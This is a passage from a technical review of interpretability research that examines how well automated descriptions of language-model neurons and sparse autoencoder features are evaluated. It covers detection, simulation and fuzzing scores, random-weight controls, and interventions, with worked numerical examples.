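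Low scores could also come from the neurons, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation. The researchers therefore looked for other directions in the same layer that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. High scores are expected because the procedure changes the direction to fit the description, and they don't show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions.

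### Retesting the best explanations

Huang and colleagues built new tests for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To test whether a neuron activated on text that fit its explanation, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 fitting words or phrases and put each into a sentence. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the rest. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that did activate the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those tokens fit the explanation.

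On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones do contain information about their neurons. But about a third of the words that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of what activated it was something else. For example, the "days of the week" neuron activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group of top explanations, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the better ones.

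Poor explanations could still get high scores because GPT-4's score came from the five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random texts will hardly ever include "2001", so this error would rarely lower the score.

The retest counts any activation above zero, however weak, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations can still have low recall. This may account for some of the gap.

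Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those in the full collection contain the words "related to". For "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether "mozzarella" or "lasagne" should activate the neuron. Someone has to decide this before constructing a concept vector, and the F1 score depends on the decision.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations of groups of neurons with similar explanations, to predict whether a text fits the explanation. The F1 score rose to 0.73 with 16 such neurons, compared with 0.69 for 16 neurons chosen at random from the same layer. A probe trained on labelled examples can evidently predict most concepts from almost any small group of neurons, so its success doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

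The intervention test measured whether explanations help to find the neurons a model uses for a task. The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. For unit conversion, with prompts such as "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (3.2", the researchers collected the neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers and ranked them by GPT-4's score. They then replaced the activations of the top few per cent with those from a prompt with a different number, and checked whether the model gave that prompt's answer.

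On most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons changed it more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons the researchers picked because their activations followed the relevant tokens in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons picked this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The layer therefore contained neurons that affected the answer, but GPT-4's explanations failed to identify them.

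Huang and colleagues never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected. This result is weaker evidence against the explanations, because a concept can be spread over hundreds of neurons, and the explanation of each neuron can still be correct.

### Neurons in a 2026 model

GPT-2 XL is now only of historical interest, but whether neurons can be described well is an open question again. Since the work on GPT-2 XL, researchers have spent much of their time on sparse autoencoder features, partly because single neurons had seemed too polysemantic to describe. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are much easier to describe than they had seemed. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small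 MLPs, called experts.

The researchers first deleted the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's contribution therefore comes from its strongest activations, which the researchers set out to describe. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested these in several ways.

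In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast because it rarely contains anything close to the described concept. Suppose a neuron fires only on passages about Colorado, and its description is the overly broad "US states". A test uses 100 passages that make the neuron fire and 100 random ones, two of which mention some other state. The judge says yes to all of the first hundred and to two of the second, so its accuracy is

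$$\frac{100 + 98}{200} = 99\%$$

The accuracy of "US states" depends almost entirely on the comparison texts. If the second hundred texts were all about Utah and Texas, its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

Accuracy in a balanced test can also make a description seem more precise than it is in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the neuron fires in 100, and the judge correctly identifies 95 of them. The judge also wrongly predicts firing in 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 passages. The precision is then 95/5,090, or about 2%. It would be far higher if nearly all of the judge's errors were missed firings, so the two error rates matter more than overall accuracy.

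The simulation test is closer to Bills and colleagues' ablation score. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, within the range of strong activations. The researchers remove the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this test. For example, if removing a neuron does 100 units of damage and at most 80 can be repaired, they would repair about 58.

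This test gives better evidence than a correlation would, because mistakes count more where the model's predictions depend on the neuron. A description that is too broad is also less likely to pass. For the Colorado neuron, the description "US states" would produce strong simulated activations on "Texas", where the real neuron doesn't activate. How much this lowers the score still depends on how many other states the test passages mention.

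Both tests check a description of when the neuron fires, not of what it does to the output. When the researchers put a simulated activation into the model, the neuron's own weights determine that activation's effect on later layers.

In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These descriptions clearly identify something that activates the neurons, but as with LINE's generated images, the strongest trigger may be only part of what a neuron responds to.

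Huang and colleagues' F1 of 0.56 can't be compared directly with the 95%, because they used words chosen to fit the description and counted even the weakest activations, while the detection test used random text for contrast. The newer descriptions are very probably much better, given how far the models that write them have improved, but measuring the difference would require running the same test on both sets.

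### How far the results depend on the texts

Within days, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Tigges and colleagues' conclusions depend on the texts they used. Interpretability is most useful if it can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on familiar text may not help. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions would fail these tests. OpenAI had raised the same concern about its own work in 2023, warning that even high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts".

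Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado and, more rarely, to tornadoes. Someone testing it on texts that seldom mention tornadoes could easily miss the second use and take "Colorado" for a complete description. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers, where the names given to units changed from one image collection to another.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router decides which tokens each expert receives, which adds another kind of selection. A neuron that receives only tokens from legal documents may look like a specialist in contracts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers have not repeated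 this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

The same study tested the claim that a model needs only its strongest activations. Across 23 models, it measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share was 12% when the ranking included the shared expert, which processes every token and which they had left untouched. A full account of how a large model processes one token would therefore have to combine a huge number of neuron descriptions, though this doesn't make any single description wrong.

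Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than explaining a whole model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to trace the neurons involved in a behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as sparse autoencoder features.

The most ambitious claim about neurons is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who worked on both the OpenAI and the Goodfire studies. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in another model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign counts as a separate pole. The essay puts the corresponding share in the OpenAI project at about 1.7% of neurons, by that project's most generous measure. The models and measures differ, so the increase is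 not all progress. Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary and says it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

How a neuron acquired its several uses also matters for describing it. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its uses unrelated. Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises this way, as a neuron grows from one use into a neighbouring one. If so, a good description may often exist but be hard to find from a list of texts that activate the neuron.

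Another of these neurons responds to the *Titanic*. Cammarata's analysis tool had assigned it several unrelated functions, but in many of the texts that activated it, the next word was "boat". The tool missed this pattern because it analyzed only the words before the activation.

### What a neuron adds to the output

An input-based description covers what makes a neuron fire, and an output-based description covers the effect the neuron then has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Full stops" is a correct input-based description in both cases, and no collection of texts and the neuron's activations on them would distinguish the two.

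An MLP neuron can add only one thing, in varying amounts. Let $h$ be the vector that the model keeps for a token and that each layer adds to, known as the residual stream. A neuron with activation $a$ changes it to

$$h' = h + a\,w$$

where $w$ is a vector that training has fixed for that neuron. The model scores each possible next token $t$ by comparing the final $h$ with a vector $u_t$ for that token. If one ignores the later layers and the rescaling before the last step, the neuron changes the score of $t$ by $a\,(u_t \cdot w)$. Listing the tokens whose scores rise most gives a simple output-based description, without any probing dataset.

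In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read the output vectors with a more refined tool, the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

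The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it activates on prompts about two unrelated topics, password-cracking software and the New Testament. In both cases, its output promotes the name "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John, which is understandable because a prompt asking who wrote the fourth Gospel need not contain the name.

Labelling such prompts would not help either, because a human label can be right about the text and still be the wrong evidence for an output-based description. If annotators marked every text that contains the word "John", they would mark neither prompt, and "John" would have a recall of zero on them. Anyone relying on the four scores for activation would then reject the phrase that best describes what the neuron does.

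The neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative. In Llama and many other recent models, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from $h$, a gate $g$ and a second value $v$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,v \qquad\text{with}\qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the activation can be strong only when the gate is open (clearly positive). With $g = 4$ and $v = -2$, the activation is about −7.9. With $g = -4$ and the same $v$, it is only 0.14. If $u_{\text{John}} \cdot w$ is −0.5, the open gate raises the score of "John" by 3.9, and the closed gate lowers it by 0.07. A describer that looked only at this neuron's highest activations would therefore see cases where the neuron has almost no effect.

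A fixed vector could still combine unrelated concepts, for instance by raising "John" and "granite" together. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' failure to change an answer through a single neuron, and suggests that such a failure may not count against the neuron's description.

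Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that each kind of description does better on its own test, so a complete description of the John neuron would need both parts, roughly "adds the name John when the answer to a question is a John". The second half is a guess based on two prompts, and a question about John Lennon would be an obvious next test.

### Neurons compared with trained classifiers

To find harmful requests among a model's inputs, one can collect labelled examples and train a classifier, much as one would train an attribute predictor. It takes less work to use descriptions of the model's neurons to find one that already responds to such requests, and then watch its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared these approaches. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar texts,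 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This detection result is quite favourable to neurons. They needed no extra training, and they needed labels only for testing, as any detector does. They also beat keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than particular words, since a request for a dangerous recipe can avoid every obvious term. Where good labels exist, though, training on them is usually worthwhile. Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. This worked about as well as trained methods, and steering is a better test of output-based descriptions than detection is.

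Detection performance is much weaker evidence of a description's fidelity. Suppose a test collection has 1,000 harmless texts and 1,000 harmful ones, 300 of which give instructions for making explosives. A neuron described as "instructions for making explosives" activates on 290 of those 300, on none of the other harmful texts, and on 10 harmless texts about demolition. The description's precision and recall are both 290/300, or about 0.97. As a detector of harmful text, however, the neuron finds only 29% of the harmful texts. Almost any classifier trained to detect harmful text would do better because it learned the whole category, even though the neuron's description is accurate for the narrower category it names.

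A wrong description can also seem accurate. If most of the harmful texts came from one internet forum, a neuron that responds to the forum's layout would detect them well, and "harmful requests" would look like a good description of it. Testing the neuron on harmful requests from elsewhere, or on harmless posts from the same forum, such as soup recipes, would reveal the mistake.

Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the J-lens readings of their output. Good detection could therefore come from the passages even if some of the descriptions were wrong. Choosing neurons from the descriptions alone, then repeating this with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons, would show how much the descriptions contribute.

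## Describing the features of sparse autoencoders

Some neurons respond to several different things, which makes them hard to describe. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, and researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning and so be easier to describe than a neuron.

### How an SAE finds features

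Let $h$ be the vector of activations at the layer for one token. The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and the vector $d_j$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

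$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

averaged over many tokens. The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sum penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the SAE has three directions of length 1: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The SAE can rebuild the activation vector $(3, 4)$ exactly from the first two directions, with activations 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with activation 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ in the first case and $5\lambda$ in the second, so training favours using the third direction. If the model uses that direction for French text, the SAE has a feature for French, even though nobody labelled any text as French.

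Real SAEs are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,304 activations of one layer of Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 features. In their main comparison, about 160 of these features were active on a typical token.

In a concept bottleneck model, engineers name the concepts before training, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces numbered features that still need descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline that runs 10 million tokens through the model, then gives 40 short passages that activate a feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens highlighted. For a feature that activated on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", Llama described words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.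 The procedure is label-free in the stricter sense, and describing a million features this way would cost about $200.

The choice of passages affects the descriptions, as it does for neurons. Descriptions based only on the most activating passages were concise but missed weaker activations. Sampling passages evenly across the activation range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be informative.

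### Detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues simulated every activation for GPT-2 XL, but doing this for millions of features is too expensive. The research group EleutherAI instead used two yes-or-no tests, which it illustrated with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

In detection, a judge model reads a feature's description and decides which whole passages activate the feature. Suppose the feature activates on "stop" in "We won't stop until midnight". With the correct description, the judge should accept that passage and reject "The train was late again". EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random ones. In fuzzing, the passages have marks around certain tokens, and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. It should accept "We won't «stop» until midnight" and reject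 "We won't stop until «midnight»".

A description can do well on detection but poorly on fuzzing. A judge given "determination to carry on" could probably pick the midnight sentence out of a set of random sentences, but would struggle to say which token should be marked. Paulo and colleagues mention the opposite case, where a description names the right tokens but omits the context in which the feature activates on them. Such a description can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

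Neither test is good at exposing descriptions that are too broad, such as "the word 'stop'", because random passages are as easy to tell apart from activating ones here as they were for the Colorado neuron. EleutherAI acknowledges this bias towards recall. It also found that its judge was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, so its fuzzing scores were a poor measure of precision. When a model wrote new sentences from the descriptions, a significant fraction of the descriptions produced no sentence that activated the feature.

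The tests are much cheaper than earlier methods, though. EleutherAI estimated a cost of $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, compared with about $200,000. The average of the two scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61.

Scores from different pipelines are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores. Prompts can also be oddly worded. For example, the detection prompt printed in that paper tells the judge to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection passages have no marked tokens.

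### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Random weights make a useful control for these scores, because a network that has learned nothing has no learned concepts to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of the models:

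- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a model with random weights except for its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the version that received noise scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly in small models, but their gap with the trained version narrowed as the models grew.

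A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it turns the same token into the same vector every time and then applies the same fixed weights. The token can therefore still be identified from the network's activations. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated most on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes, which had only that word in common. Llama's description began with people who train others, so it fitted only the coaches. Fresh noise removes this regularity by giving the same token a different vector each time.

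Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on particular tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 bits if the feature activates on only one token and 2 bits if its activation is split equally among four. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but tended to stay low in the random models. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and good descriptions.

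A high description score is therefore evidence that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature. "The word 'trainers'" would be a faithful description of the feature in the untrained network, but it would only describe information about spelling that a network with random weights preserves.

Defenders of SAEs made a similar point in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They said that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which would explain the similar scores, and that all the features sampled from the random models were of this kind. One commenter quoted an earlier test by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE in that test also found many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

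This is a good defence of SAEs but not of the score. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. An average description score does not show this difference, so anyone who reports one should also give the score for a random network.

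### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions $d_j$ keep their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random, and training changes only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

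GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each SAE, then predicted whether each feature would be active on 50 activating and 50 random passages. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the paper's abstract). With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 (guessing would score 0.5).

The table gives three other measures for the same type of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in $h$ that the SAE reproduces. Label accuracy is how well the single best feature predicts labels such as the topic of a news story. The editing score measures whether swapping feature activations changes one fact about Paris, for example, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

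| SAE | Explained variance | Label accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs. That conclusion is generous because it relies on the best frozen version for each measure, and no single version comes close to the fully trained SAEs on all three. Across several layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on label accuracy and 20 of 30 on editing.

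The description scores also need care. They test when a feature is active, which is up to the encoder, and the soft-frozen version leaves the encoder free to learn. Its directions are not very random either. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, training can move the feature to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

The feature can then have a cosine of 0.6 with the direction of a concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show that random features are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is a better test of whether they are, and most of its features scored poorly.

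Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying for SAEs. They built each vector of 100 numbers by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which were much more common than others. Four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from features other than the ones that produced them. A describer would still write a description of each of these features, and that description might predict the feature's activations.

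Other measures of SAE quality have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a widely used set of benchmarks and found that two should not be used and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

### When one description fits many features

A description can accurately describe a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had described by hand, taken from two language models. There were only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other feature. The most common description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

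Identifying one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. The descriptions supplied 6.65 bits on average. With 2.85 bits still missing, a reader is about as uncertain as if there were $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ equally likely features.

The 82.1% is not an estimate for SAE features in general, because the collection covers many features from the same area of grammar, with descriptions such as "plural subjects" and "promotes plural verbs". Two models may also each have a feature for plural nouns, in which case the shared description is correct. But the annotators noted real differences that the descriptions left out. Some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, others in scientific texts, and some predicted "are" or "were".

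Detection does not penalise such omissions because its random passages rarely activate a similar feature. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which compares passages that activate only the described feature with passages that activate only a similar one. Suppose one feature activates on plural nouns in algebra and another on plural nouns in cookery. The description "plural nouns" fits both "the matrices commute" and "the onions brown" equally well, so its score would be about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1. McCann has not yet tried this with a judge model. Another proposal, which needs less computation, is to divide each detection score by the number of features with the same description. This seems too crude, since it would lower the score of a good description whenever another layer had a similar feature.

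### Is the SAE or the describer at fault?

A description can score low because the describer missed a clear pattern or because the feature has none. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object to description scores for this reason in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. *DECODE*, a system that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, has people determine which explanation applies.

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three language models describe each feature, and each description receives three scores. An expert first compares similar features, then checks the descriptions against activating passages and decides what went wrong with any descriptions that don't fit. Every feature ends up in one of five categories. Some of the examples below are invented.

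| Category | Source of the fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two features divide mathematical terms between them for no apparent reason |
| Noisy activation | SAE | The activating passages have nothing in common |
| Missed syntax | Describer | A feature for misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve" gets the description "informal messages" |
| Missed context | Describer | A feature for plural nouns in algebra gets the description "plural nouns" |
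| Well explained | None | |

A better prompt may fix a description that misses the context, but if the SAE has split a feature arbitrarily, only a new SAE can fix that. Scoring features one at a time would not reveal such a split, because each half may look perfectly clear by itself.

Human labels are used again here, when someone judges the descriptions. Kim and colleagues tried the system with three experts on an SAE with 16,384 features. Because that is far too many to inspect one by one, a classifier learns from the features the experts have labelled and assigns categories to the rest. Agreement among the three describers also serves as a sign of reliability, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that describers can share biases. If they all see the same activating passages, they can easily miss the same context.

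### SAE features compared with probes and annotations

If labels for a concept exist, an ordinary probe can use them directly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on SAE features computed from those activations. The SAE classifier did not outperform the ordinary one, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

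This is not surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activations and can't add information to them. It could still have made the information easier to use, which was the hope for small or noisy datasets. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that SAE probes that combined information from all the tokens in a text seemed to outperform ordinary probes. The advantage shrank in a fairer comparison, where the ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

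Peng and colleagues instead defend SAEs as a way to produce a list of candidate concepts to search, whereas a researcher has to think of a concept before using a probe. A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines can look for features that predict clicks and then read their descriptions. This distinction is sensible, and the results on probing don't count against using SAEs this way.

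Searching a long list of features turns up some that match the labels by chance. Suppose each of 73,728 features were equally likely to be active or inactive on each of 20 labelled headlines. Each feature would have a $211/2^{20}$, or about 0.0002, chance of matching at least 18 of the labels, so around 15 features would do so by luck. Testing the candidates on new headlines would eliminate nearly all of these chance matches.

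Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, mention that Klotz and colleagues (2026) checked the features of vision SAEs against human annotations in CUB and COCO. Network Dissection does something similar for channels, and both methods are limited to the concepts that annotators recorded.

Chiaburu and colleagues did not use concept annotations. They divided each image into patches, captioned every patch, and had a language model describe each feature from the captions and activations. A model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other images, as in the original test on GPT-2 XL. Across their SAEs, the score for these predictions did not correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, which also did not correlate with one another. An SAE with better sparsity or reconstruction may therefore have features that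 are no easier to describe.

A model may use a feature that matches no label. Peng and colleagues list a feature described as "something that ends in 'it'". No collection of topic labels would contain this concept, but it could help a model produce rhymes. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that activated on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but made "she", "her" and "herself" more likely as the next word. Labels for the input would not identify this feature or the neuron that adds "John".

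### Predicting sentiment, steering it and judging it

Suppose a language model reads film reviews and answers whether each one is positive, and an SAE feature described as "positive sentiment" is active on most of the favourable reviews. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or carry the model's own judgement of it, and that these claims require different tests.

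Testing whether the feature predicts sentiment requires reviews that people have labelled and that were not used to choose the feature. A fair comparison is a probe trained with the same labels. If the feature agrees with 90% of the labels on new reviews, it is a good predictor, regardless of what the model does with it.

To test steering, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, then check whether the text becomes more favourable while staying fluent and on topic. For comparison, they should also try other directions of the same size and a plain instruction to be positive. Peng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) found prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAE steering. Successful steering would still not show that the model uses the feature when it reads a review, because a feature that promotes the word "wonderful" could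 make any text more cheerful.

Reviews that the model gets wrong can help identify features that may represent its judgement. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly but takes the other 100, which are sarcastic, literally. Suppose also that feature A is active exactly on the reviews that people labelled positive, and feature B exactly on those the model calls positive.

| Feature | Agrees with human labels | Agrees with the model's answers |
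|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 100% |

A matches human labels better, but B is more likely to represent the model's own judgement because it makes the same mistakes as the model. A may contain information that the model doesn't use.

Agreement with the answers is still only a correlation, so researchers then have to remove B and see whether "positive" answers turn into "negative" ones. The removal has to leave the SAE's own errors out of the result. Replacing $h$ with a reconstruction that lacks the feature also discards everything else the SAE failed to reproduce. If the ordinary reconstruction changes 60 answers by itself and the reconstruction without B changes 90, most of the 90 have nothing to do with B. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error, which for a single feature means changing only its own contribution:

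$$h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $z_j'$ is the new value. Setting $z_j'$ to 0 removes the feature. $z_j'$ can also be set to the feature's activation on a similar but unfavourable review, which is less likely than removal to produce activations that never occur in practice.

If the answers change, the feature affects the judgement under this intervention. Further tests would have to show that the effect occurs through the pathway the model normally uses, because *Parasite Features* documents that an edit can work through a spurious connection. If the answers don't change, another part of the network may have compensated for the edit.

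*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) develops statistical guarantees about whether an SAE as a whole preserves the model's behaviour, but such a guarantee would not show what B does.

### What discovery scores predict about interventions

Researchers usually find a feature by ranking thousands of them by how well their activations track some behaviour, then remove or amplify those at the top. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen tested how well such rankings predict the effect of the intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The researchers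 picked this example after seeing the results, but their overall figures are consistent with it.

Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations in only some directions, which is part of the problem. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ is 0 for every prompt in the dataset. The formulas $F = h_1$ and $F = h_1 + 5h_2$ then both fit the output perfectly. But an intervention that adds 0.1 to $h_2$ changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 0.5 under the second. Computing more statistics on the same prompts can't determine which formula is right. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which covers correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights.

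The model's gradient can settle it, because it comes from the network's actual weights. The gradient $\nabla F$ shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. If an intervention adds $\Delta$ to the activations, its predicted effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. With $F = h_1 + 5h_2$, the gradient is $(1, 5)$, and the edit $(0, 0.1)$ gives the correct 0.5. Each prompt needs only one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses.

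Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with interventions on four combinations of model and SAE, using eleven tasks. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for a probe.

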